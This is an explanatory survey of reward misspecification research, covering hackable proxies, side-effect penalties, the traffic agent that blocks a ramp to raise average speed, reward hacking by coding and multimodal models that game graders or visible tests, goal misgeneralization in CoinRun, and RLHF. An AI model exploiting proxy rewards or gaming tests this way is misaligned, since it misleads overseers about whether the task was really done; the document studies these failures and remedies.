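Two rewards are hackable if, for some pair of policies, switching from one policy to the other raises the score under one reward and lowers it under the other. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable. The visible and hidden scores in the box world are hackable because they rank the short and careful routes in opposite orders.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would get 1 point from the former and 2 from the latter. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. It sometimes scores two choices equally when the owner prefers one,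 but it never ranks the worse choice above the better one.

The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, with a probability of 0.6, and another cleans the attic with a probability of 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, at 0.6 to 0.5, but the owner would get 0.6 from the first and 1.5 from the second. When the robot either cleaned a room or didn't, a difference in the attic was worth a whole point, which the kitchen could match but not outweigh. With probabilities, the difference in the attic can be arbitrarily small, so the kitchen can outweigh it.

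Skalse and colleagues proved that if the set of policies contains all stochastic policies, meaning those that may choose actions with any probabilities, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank every pair of policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Any useful proxy that omits something affecting the ranking can therefore be hacked. The proof uses the fact that expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. Unless both rewards use the same weights up to scale, small changes to those frequencies can be combined so that a tiny gain in what the proxy includes accompanies a larger loss in what it omits.

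Only some restrictions on the set of policies weaken this conclusion. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal, or only those that are nearly deterministic, makes no difference, because both sets still leave room for small adjustments in every direction. With a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones in a finite world, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a minor correction by requiring that the policies' visit frequencies not all lie on a single line. But the theorem shows only that an unhackable proxy exists, so the designer's own proxy may still be hackable, as with the attic-only reward. Neural-network policies also usually choose among actions with adjustable probabilities, which puts them closer to the sets where restriction makes no difference.

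Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is arguably too strict. It counts a reversal even if the loss is tiny and training is unlikely to reach the policies involved. It also counts policies that score badly on the proxy but very well on the true reward. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward would be hackable if the robot could solve climate change by neglecting the dishes, though that outcome would be no cause for concern. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the standard clearly too restrictive and proposes a different definition. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible policy, so a designer who wants assurance must limit the policies or the amount of optimisation. The theorem does not estimate how often a hackable reward leads to bad behaviour.

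### Charging for side effects

One way to limit the damage is to charge the agent for disturbing the world, without listing every disturbance that matters. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use this formula at each step:

total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

Here d measures how far the current state departs from a baseline, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a suitable β, an agent walks round a vase because the detour loses little reward, but still breaks eggs to make an omelette because the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty.

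Both the measure and the baseline are easy to get wrong. In the box world, measuring whether the agent can still return to the baseline state fails because neither route allows it. An agent that pushes the box to the right can push it back, but then the agent is on the other side of the box. Both routes get the maximum penalty, so the shorter one still scores higher. Krakovna and colleagues replaced this measure with relative reachability, which averages how much harder each possible state has become to reach. A box in the corner rules out every state in which the box is anywhere else, so the short route now gets a larger penalty. Agents trained with this penalty took the careful route. So did agents trained with a related measure, attainable utility, which is based on how well the agent could still do on a range of other goals.

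Using the world's starting state as the baseline gives the agent a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In one test, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to prevent a customer from eating it. When the baseline was instead what would have happened if the agent had never acted, an agent that had earned its reward by rescuing a vase from the belt put it back to be smashed, because the vase would have been smashed without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step. Even this version fails when doing nothing is dangerous. For a car on a winding road, doing nothing always results in a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

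The good results in the box world also came partly from tuning. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score, which a designer with an incomplete goal could not see. The exact method is limited to small worlds because it compares every state with every other. A ten-by-ten grid without walls that contains one agent and one box has 9,900 states and so about 98 million pairs. A second box takes the number of pairs past 200 billion. Approximations can handle larger worlds. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applied attainable utility in a grid world where the agent sees 625 cells at a time, and the agent spared fragile green patterns that an agent without the penalty destroyed. A street or an airfield is still far more complex, and it is much harder there to say what counts as doing nothing.

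### Treating the reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that an agent should treat the reward it receives as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret that evidence in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

In their example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. The robot later meets lava, which Alice never thought about. A robot that takes the reward literally drives straight through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot consider many possible true rewards and ask how likely Alice would have been to write this particular proxy if each of them were the right one. They assume that

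P(proxy | true reward, training world) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is the true reward that the robot would be expected to earn in the training world by following the proxy. (This β is unrelated to the one above and measures how good Alice is at designing rewards.) Bayes' rule then turns these probabilities into a distribution over what Alice might have meant.

The training world contained no lava, so lava's value could not have affected the robot's behaviour there or Alice's choice of proxy. Suppose the robot starts out thinking that crossing lava is equally likely to be worth 5, 0 or −50 points. All three values explain Alice's proxy equally well, so the proxy doesn't reduce the robot's uncertainty. If crossing saves 4 steps at 1 point each, a literal robot, which values lava at 0, calculates a gain of 4 points and crosses. A cautious robot that plans for the worst case calculates a loss of 46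 and goes round. In the tests, this combination of inference and caution did substantially better than taking the reward literally.

Krakovna and colleagues object that the method depends on the reward having been right for the training world, and in the box world it wasn't. The box is there during training, and the written reward sends the agent down the route that puts the box in the corner. By the formula above, a designer who cared about the box would have been unlikely to choose that reward, so the agent would wrongly become more confident that the box doesn't matter. The lagoon in CoastRunners would mislead the agent in the same way, because it was on the training map. A penalty for side effects doesn't depend on the designer's choice of reward in this way, so the two remedies could complement each other.

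Exact inference also takes a lot of computation, because it requires working out how the robot would behave under every proxy that Alice might have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. Planning for the worst case can make the robot too cautious. It has no more evidence about a newly paved road than about lava, so it may avoid both.

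## Traffic, epidemic and insulin simulations: stronger agents, same flawed reward

A flawed reward may do little damage while the agent is too weak to exploit it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this by keeping flawed rewards fixed and making the agents more capable. They used a simulation of highway traffic, a simulated COVID-19 epidemic in which the agent sets lockdown rules, a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes to whom the agent gives insulin, and the Atari shooting game Riverraid. For each, they wrote a true reward, which the agent never received in training, and one to four flawed proxies.

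Some of the nine proxies count the right things but give one of them too little weight. Others get the concept wrong by using a different measure for it or changing what counts. One has the wrong scope because it covers only part of the road.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of flaw | True reward fell as agents grew stronger | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | too little weight on acceleration | weights | no | no |
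| Traffic | too little weight on lane changes | weights | yes | yes |
| Traffic | average speed replaces commute time | concept | yes | yes |
| Traffic | speed counted only near the merge | scope | yes | yes |
| Epidemic | too little weight on health | weights | no | no |
| Epidemic | political cost left out | concept | yes | yes |
| Riverraid | too little weight on smooth movement | weights | no | no |
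| Riverraid | penalty for shooting added | concept | no | no |
| Insulin | health risk replaces cost | concept | yes | no |

Rewards that gave goals the wrong weights did harm in one case out of four, while rewards that measured the wrong concept did harm in three out of four. Slightly misjudging the balance between goals may be safer than measuring the wrong thing, but nine deliberately flawed rewards are too few to establish this.

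Pan and colleagues varied capability in four ways: the size of the policy network, the length of training, how finely the agent could control its actions, and the quality of its observations. Stronger agents generally earned more proxy reward and less true reward. But in the traffic simulation, finer control lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. In the epidemic simulation, testing more of the population gave the agent better information, but also tended to lower the true reward, with no clear effect on the proxy.

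### The car that would not merge

In the best-known case, a learning agent drives a car on a ramp that joins a highway, and a standard model of human driving controls most of the other traffic. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards average speed, which seems reasonable because faster traffic usually gets people home sooner.

Agents with small networks merged onto the highway, while agents with larger networks stopped on the ramp and stayed there. A merging car slows the many cars already on the highway, so keeping it on the ramp raises the average speed, even though its own speed counts as zero.

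An invented example shows how average speed can rise while average journey time gets worse. Suppose 20 cars are on a two-kilometre stretch of highway and 2 are on the ramp, with new cars replacing any that leave the highway. If the ramp cars merge, all 22 travel at 20 metres per second and take 100 seconds. If the front car on the ramp stops, the highway cars speed up to 25 metres per second and take 80 seconds, while the 2 ramp cars don't move. The average speed rises from 20 to 22.7 metres per second. The average journey time of the original 22 cars reaches 127 seconds after ten minutes and 400 seconds after an hour, and it keeps growing for as long as the ramp is blocked, while the average speed stays the same.

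In *Correlated Proxies*, a later study of the same simulation, a policy that imitated ordinary driving had a true reward of −2,280. Training on the proxy lowered this to −57,380, about 25 times as bad, while training directly on the true reward gave −930.

### Why the change is sudden

Pan and colleagues call these abrupt shifts phase transitions, by analogy with water turning to ice. Agents merge up to some network size, and above it they block the ramp, with no gradual change in between.

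To see how this can happen, suppose an agent picks whichever of two strategies gives the higher average speed. As its skill increases over three levels, merging gives average speeds of 19, 20 and 21, while blocking the ramp gives 17, 19.5 and 22. The agent merges at the first two levels and blocks the ramp at the third. Commutes get shorter between the first two levels because the agent gets better at merging, so a forecast based on those levels would predict another improvement. The warning sign is that blocking has almost caught up with merging, but only someone who already knows that blocking is an option and has measured the speed it gives could see this.

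This is a serious problem for testing, because developers often try out a small system before building a large one. A clean record from the small system may reflect only its lack of skill. (How sudden a change looks also depends on how closely spaced the tested agents are, so some of these jumps might look more gradual with more sizes in between.)

Since forecasting from weaker agents can fail, Pan and colleagues suggested monitoring the stronger agent. A detector compares the agent's actions with those of a trusted policy and raises an alarm when they differ too much. The researchers tried several simple detectors, and the best one varied by task. A detector also needs a way to tell a harmful strategy from a better one, because both will differ from the trusted policy.

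### Why true reward rises before it falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) give a geometric explanation in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. Each policy is then a point in a space with one dimension for every pair of state and action. Together, the points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never act at random. As in the theorem on hackable rewards, the return is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so each reward corresponds to a direction in this space.

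Training on a proxy roughly means moving in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too, at least at first. Eventually the path reaches a face of the solid and has to turn to follow it. The new direction still raises the proxy, but it may lower the true reward.

As an invented example, let x measure how well the automated cars smooth highway traffic and y how much they delay traffic on the ramp, where neither can exceed 1. The proxy is 2x + y and the true reward is x − y. The proxy rises fastest when x increases twice as much as y.

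| Stage | x | y | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x reaches its limit | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Training ends | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Both rewards favour a higher x, and at first the gain from x outweighs the harm from y. Once x reaches its limit, the proxy can only be raised by increasing y. Karwowski and colleagues show that the optimisation path tends to meet later faces at closer to a right angle, so further optimisation is more likely to lower the true reward. This fall is less likely when the angle between the two rewards is smaller.

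To see how common the pattern is, the researchers generated small artificial worlds, including grids, cliffs and trees, and paired random true rewards with proxies at various distances from them. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 tests. This rate counts falls of any size and depends on how the researchers sampled the worlds and rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often a reward written by a person will fail.

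### Stopping early

If true reward rises and then falls, a designer could stop training near the peak. The difficulty is that the true reward is unknown. Karwowski and colleagues assume instead that the designer knows an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop before the next step if

proxy gained ÷ distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy's arrow

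In the example, the arrow for 2x + y has a length of √5, or about 2.24. The angle between the two rewards is about 72 degrees, so the threshold is about 2.1. Training continues along the first stretch of the path, which gains 2.24 per unit of distance, and stops at the corner because the second stretch gains only 1. The true reward is at its peak of 0.5 there. A designer who wrongly thought the angle was at most 20 degrees would get a threshold of 0.76 and continue training until the true reward fell back to 0.

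Stopping early can also be a mistake. If the true reward were x + y, which is well within 72 degrees of the proxy, the same rule would stop at 1.5 when 2 was available. The rule guards against a fall in any true reward within that angle, but most of them would have kept rising.

In the artificial worlds, the rule prevented every fall, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the kind of world. The median loss was only about 0.1% in worlds with random transitions but over 40% in the cliff worlds. Karwowski and colleagues conclude that the rule suits cases where avoiding a fall is essential. The rule requires an estimate of how wrong the reward is, and a designer who has overlooked something important will probably underestimate the error.

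### Staying near a trusted policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan start from a policy that already behaves acceptably, such as one that imitates human drivers. They call a proxy reasonable if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward in the situations this trusted policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy produces less true reward than the trusted policy does. Average speed is a reasonable proxy in this sense because it correlates with short commutes in ordinary traffic, but it no longer does when a car parks on the ramp.

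This standard is more practical than unhackability, but it is easy to meet. Exploiting the proxy doesn't count as hacking if the policy does even slightly better than the trusted one.

The remedy is a penalty for straying from the situations and actions that are common under the trusted policy. The theory behind it gives a minimum for the improvement in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

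Both gains are in standard deviations of the reward under the trusted policy, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the new policy differs from the trusted one. Suppose r is 0.8. A policy that gains 0.9 on the proxy with a χ² of 1 must gain at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38, in true reward. For a policy that gains 1.5 on the proxy with a χ² of 9, the minimum is −0.38, so it might be worse than the trusted policy. The formula doesn't apply to a policy that does things the trusted policy never does.

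Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, the KL divergence, which usually compares the actions the two policies choose. Laidlaw and colleagues changed both what the penalty compares and how steeply it rises. Their penalty compares how often the policies reach each situation as well as what they do there, because small differences in action can add up. In the insulin simulation, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step chooses almost the same actions as the trusted one, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range.

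Chi-squared also penalizes a new policy much more heavily than KL divergence does for often doing what the trusted policy rarely did. If the trusted policy spends 1% of its time with a stopped car on the ramp and the new one spends 50%, χ² is about 24 and the KL divergence is about 1.6. If the trusted policy's share is 0.1% instead, χ² rises to about 249 and the KL divergence to only about 2.8.

They tested the method on three of the environments from Pan and colleagues and on the tomato garden from the grid worlds, as well as on a language model. These are the median true rewards over five training runs, with traffic and insulin in thousands:

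| Environment | Trusted policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato garden | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The new penalty prevented hacking in all four. In traffic and insulin, agents trained with it also improved on the trusted policy by about 85% as much as agents trained on the true reward. In the epidemic, they improved by only about 11% as much. An agent penalised for unfamiliar behaviour can't improve much when the best policy is very different from the trusted one.

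These results use the best of several penalty strengths, and choosing it required the true reward. In traffic, a quarter of that strength gave a true reward of −54,350, almost as bad as no penalty. A cautious designer could instead set the strength to one standard deviation of the proxy, which the theory treats as sufficient for any positive correlation. This gave −1,850 in traffic, still better than the trusted policy, but −113,300 in insulin, well below the trusted policy's −72,600. The theorem assumes an exact calculation, but the experiments estimated the penalty with a second neural network and trained the policy imperfectly, so the guarantee doesn't fully apply in practice.

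Laidlaw and colleagues also swapped the two measures in the original insulin test, where Pan and colleagues had used health risk as the proxy and cost as the true reward. Both versions show that optimising one measure can damage the other, but neither shows which one a designer ought to care about.

Researchers still use these environments to test remedies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects a flawed proxy using comparisons between pairs of runs. These comparisons came from the simulator's true reward because getting enough of them from human experts would have cost too much, so the tests don't show how well the method handles real people's mistakes. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains against the worst true reward consistent with the assumed correlation between the proxy and the true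 reward. In its epidemic test, the true reward gives political cost, which the proxy omits, the same weight as infections.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) presents a method that gives less weight to rewards when value estimates or human raters disagree. The method reduced hacking by up to 93.6% in tests on other environments. It assumes that rewards are most wrong where they are most uncertain, which may not hold for the car on the ramp, because average speed is easy to measure exactly but is the wrong quantity to reward.

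### Does more capability mean more hacking?

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Wang, Tian and colleagues assume that hacking gets worse as models get smarter, and try to explain why. They argue that any reward compresses complicated human aims into a simple score, so good and bad behaviour can receive the same score. A stronger optimiser is better at finding the bad behaviour. There is some evidence for a threshold of the kind Pan and colleagues found. In the coding environment of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), visible hacking appeared only in models large enough to work out what the grader would accept, an ability that was tested directly.

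Other recent studies found the opposite. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents a visible set of tests and scored them on a hidden set. Strong and weak models did almost equally well on the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the hidden tests. The gap between visible and hidden scores shrank as general ability rose, but it never reached zero. Some of the weaker models' gap may reflect an inability to write programs that work in general, which is hard to distinguish from gaming the tests. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studied models that handle both images and text, also found less hacking in larger models. With the paper's better reward and clean data, the largest model (32 billion parameters) still hacked in 11.9% of cases. When the reward checked only the outcome, training still pushed that model in the wrong direction on average.

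These comparisons rarely isolate capability, because models of different sizes also differ in their training, prompts and tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, therefore draws no general conclusion about scale. It cites a comparison within one model family in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The difference points to training rather than size, though it comes from only one pair of models.

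The evidence doesn't support a general rule that more capable agents hack more. Even in the original experiments, the true reward fell for only five of the nine proxies. A better predictor may be whether doing the job properly can earn the highest score. A coding agent can pass every visible test by writing a correct program, so a more skilled one has less need to cheat. In the traffic simulation, blocking the ramp scores higher than even the best merging, so greater skill can make an agent more likely to block it.

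## CoinRun: a correct reward and a wrong lesson

In the video game CoinRun, an agent earns the highest possible score by doing the job properly, but agents trained on it still learned to do something else. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game and set out its rules. The character starts at the far left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a single coin. Collecting the coin is the only source of reward, hitting an obstacle is fatal, and a level ends after at most 1,000 time steps. A program generates the levels, so an agent can practise on as many different ones as its designers like, but the coin is always at the far right.

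Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps. They then tested it on levels where the coin was placed randomly within reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers adopted the name "goal misgeneralization" for this failure when they revised the paper in 2022.

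### How often the agent missed the coin

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. Their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, while a crude policy that only moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%. The agent therefore probably collected most of its coins because they happened to lie in its way, and its small advantage may come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level it passed the coin and then kept jumping against the right-hand wall, with the coin in view behind it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, similarly found that making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's reward.

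Koch and colleagues also tested what the agent was pursuing instead. They let the character pass through the wall at the end of the level, where the coin used to be. The agent reached this wall 114 times and ran through it every time, so it had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall. Training also used a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference. The critic had therefore learned to associate reward with the wall, a different wrong lesson from the same correct rewards.

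Koch and colleagues trained further agents with the coin in a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. The agents ran past the coin less often as this share rose, and even 2% cut these failures sharply. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins only in the last fifth of the level, but anywhere within it, learned to collect them even when they were elsewhere.

### Two goals that fit the same rewards

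CoinRun's reward has no fault like the boat race's, which someone could have found by studying the scoring rule and map. In every training level, the agent earned the same reward for going to the coin as for going to the right-hand end, as with the tidying robot whose box always stood by the window. The designers showed the goal in an incomplete set of situations. Koch and colleagues suspect that the agent learned to move right because that rule is simpler.

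The two problems also show up differently in an agent's score. The circling boat got an excellent score, whereas the CoinRun agent scored badly on its own training reward once the coin moved. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that one system can have both problems if its designers specify the goal imperfectly and it then generalises badly.

Shah and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity with an example small enough to check by hand. A booking assistant learns a customer's taste in flights by scoring each flight on its cost, its number of stops and whether it is at night, and looking for weights that predict the customer's past choices. The customer's real weights are −1, −5 and −3, so all three count against a flight. The assistant happens to learn 1, −5 and 2, as if the customer liked high prices and night flights. The first two lists below follow their example,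 and the third is invented.

| List | Flight | Customer's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cost 7, non-stop, night (chosen) | −10 | 9 |
| 1 | cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| 1 | cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| 2 | cost 8, non-stop, night (chosen) | −11 | 10 |
| 2 | cost 5, one stop, night | −13 | 2 |
| 2 | cost 7, one stop, day | −12 | 2 |
| 3 | cost 4, non-stop, day | −4 | 4 |
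| 3 | cost 9, non-stop, night | −12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights predict the customer's past choices perfectly, because the customer took the only non-stop flight each time. When every flight is non-stop, the assistant books the expensive night flight, which the customer likes least.

Shah and colleagues give a general definition with two parts. In the new situation, the system must still have the abilities that the intended goal requires, and its behaviour must fit some other goal instead of the intended one. They count an ability as present if a little extra tuning would bring it out, and they call this part of the definition provisional. The definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

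A new situation can arise just because a system runs for longer than it did in training. In another of their examples, an agent on a grid earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point when a monster catches it without a shield. A shield earns nothing, but it destroys the next monster that attacks. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps almost always had monsters around them. In tests lasting 200 steps, they went on collecting shields after destroying the monsters, so they got fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200.

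### Is this just ordinary failure under changed conditions?

Machine learning systems often do badly when conditions change, and a reader could reasonably ask whether CoinRun is more than another example of this. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that it may seem unfair to expect an agent to choose the coin when nothing in training distinguished the coin from the end of the level. More varied training, which solved the problem in CoinRun, is also a standard fix for other failures in unfamiliar conditions.

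Shah and colleagues accept that goal misgeneralization is one kind of failure under changed conditions, but they argue that it can do more harm because the agent keeps its skill while pursuing the wrong aim. They tested an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had trained alongside a bot that knew the order. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is an ordinary failure. When they replaced the bot with one that always took a wrong order, the agent crossed the terrain as skilfully as before and followed the bot, losing points at sphere after sphere. Its score ended up far below zero, whereas standing still or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

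The distinction also affects the choice of remedy, because training that makes an agent's skills more reliable but leaves its goal wrong could make the outcome worse.

The CoinRun agent's tendency to run right, even through a wall, hardly counts as a goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) offers better evidence that agents can have consistent aims in unfamiliar situations. The researchers trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, some of them in two stages with different objects. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Nothing in training rewarded a consistent order of preference. Yet when the researchers gave each object a single score, based on three quarters of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted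 the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing.

### What decides which goal an agent learns

Which goal an agent learns depends partly on luck. Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow gem in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star, which suggested that it relied more on colour than on shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek investigated this preference in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) by training more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze.

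In one experiment, 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights and the training levels, learned to reach a yellow line. When they then had to choose between a green line and a yellow gem, many preferred the line and others preferred the gem, and most were as skilful as before. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute much of this variation to the way computers store images, with yellow as a mixture of red and green. An agent that had learned to detect the yellow line by its green component would go to the green line, while one that relied on the red component would go to the gem. Their statistical test supported this explanation but left much of the variation unexplained.

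Retraining a system can change its goal even when the reward, the training method and the kind of levels stay the same, so earlier test results may not hold for the retrained system. Some differences are also too rare to show up in a few runs. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one remained highly capable while strongly preferring a white gem to a yellow line.

Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour in their mazes, so the preference for colour isn't a general rule. They also found that agents trained with one object and then with another still valued features of the first. When the two objects shared a colour or a shape, reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences significantly. Their model predicts an agent's preferences from its training history with good accuracy, though only for simple objects in small mazes. Developers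 who train a system in several stages, as they do with language models, may therefore need to know about every stage to predict what the system will pursue.

### Finding the situations that separate two goals

The 2% that made such a difference in CoinRun may not be enough in other tasks, as Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose a mouse in a maze earns 1 point for reaching a piece of cheese, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 points per level on average. Training rarely finds the exact best policy, and if it stops within 0.01 points of the best average, it may produce a mouse that always goes to the corner. The paper proves a general version of this result, which shows that training can produce the wrong goal but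 not how likely that is.

In these experiments, standard training on this task produced the wrong goal until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the levels. The threshold was about the same in a maze with keys and chests, and about 1% in a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish.

Their remedy is to choose training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible return in a level and what the agent actually gets. The mouse that always goes to the corner has almost no regret when the cheese is there. When the cheese is elsewhere, its regret can be as high as 1. A program that keeps selecting high-regret levels will find the informative ones, even if the designers don't know what wrong goal the agent is learning. In the cheese maze, every version of this method worked when only 1% of the original levels had the cheese outside the corner.

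The method depends on a good estimate of regret. The most reliable version calculated the best possible return exactly, which can rarely be done outside a small maze. A more realistic version used the best return that the agent had achieved so far. In the maze with keys and chests, the agent seldom did well by chance in the levels that mattered, so the estimated regret for those levels was too low, and one version of the method did worse than standard training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that designers can train the agent in the rare situations and that the reward is correct in those situations too. If neither the original levels nor the program's changes to them ever move the cheese, the method can't select levels where the cheese has moved.

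Another approach is to ask a person which goal is right. Armstrong and colleagues used their company's proprietary algorithm to collect images, without any rewards, from 50 levels with the coin in a random place, and to work out two possible goals. A person then chose between two pictures, one for each goal. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of test levels, up from 59.13%. An agent that pursued both goals without asking collected it in 65.42%. These are clear improvements, but the algorithm needs images from the new situation in advance, and it had to separate only two goals. Armstrong and colleagues did not report how well an agent would do if it had trained with the coin in random places from the start, so it is hard to tell how much of the problem remained.

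### A checked reward is not enough

A system trained in one environment and used in another can fail even after its designers have confirmed that the reward is correct. They also have to find what stayed constant during training and vary it. In CoinRun, this was the coin's position. For an AI pilot moved from a flight simulator to a real aircraft, it could be almost anything the simulator keeps constant. Shah and colleagues include the absence of a major world war among the things that stay constant while today's systems train.

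Nobody knows how many of these fixed features matter. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many of their examples were designed to fail, and they suggest estimating what fraction of fixed features cause this kind of failure when varied. A correct reward is still useful in such tests, because it falls when the agent pursues the wrong goal. The researchers could see the problem in the CoinRun agent's low score as soon as they moved the coin, but a team that first measures the score after deployment will find the problem only once the system has begun to fail.

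## Rewards learned from human judgement

A program can check whether a game character has touched a coin, but nobody knows how to write one that checks whether a summary is fair or a backflip is graceful. People can recognise both, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has them judge examples of behaviour. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and its predictions serve as the reward.

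The best-known early example of learning rewards from human judgement is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind. Training an agent can take thousands of hours of experience, far more than people could score by hand. In this project, human raters saw less than 1% of what the agent did, and a reward model trained on their judgements scored the rest.

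### From comparisons to a reward

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a standard learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. Training adjusts the reward model to fit all the answers so far.

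Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to give them consistent scores. To turn comparisons into numbers, they used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that resembles the rating system for chess players. If R(A) is the total reward that the reward model predicts for clip A, the probability that a person prefers A to B is

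P(A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If the reward model gives A a total of 2 and B a total of 1, then P is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. If the person picks A, training moves the two totals further apart, by an amount proportional to 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. If the person picks B, training moves them in the opposite direction, by an amount proportional to 0.73. The reward model therefore changes more when the person makes the choice to which it gave the lower probability.

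Adding 10 to both totals would leave the probability at 0.73. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can reveal only differences in reward. A total of 2 therefore means nothing by itself, and a reward model can rank two bad clips correctly without indicating that both are bad.

People also make careless mistakes, even when one clip is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10% of answers are random, which changes the probability to 0.9 × P + 0.05. The prediction never exceeds 0.95, so one mistake doesn't force a large change in the reward model.

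### A backflip from 900 answers

The team used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The feedback took less than an hour of a person's time, and the robot trained for about 70 hours of simulated experience. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and the resulting backflip was much less elegant. The researchers gave the feedback and judged the elegance themselves, so this difference is only suggestive.

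Tasks with a known reward gave a firmer test. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human answers nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. On one task, human answers worked better than answers calculated from the true reward, apparently because the raters had been asked to favour a robot that stood upright, which helped guide the agent's learning. Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 answers. In Q*bert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because the short clips confused the raters.

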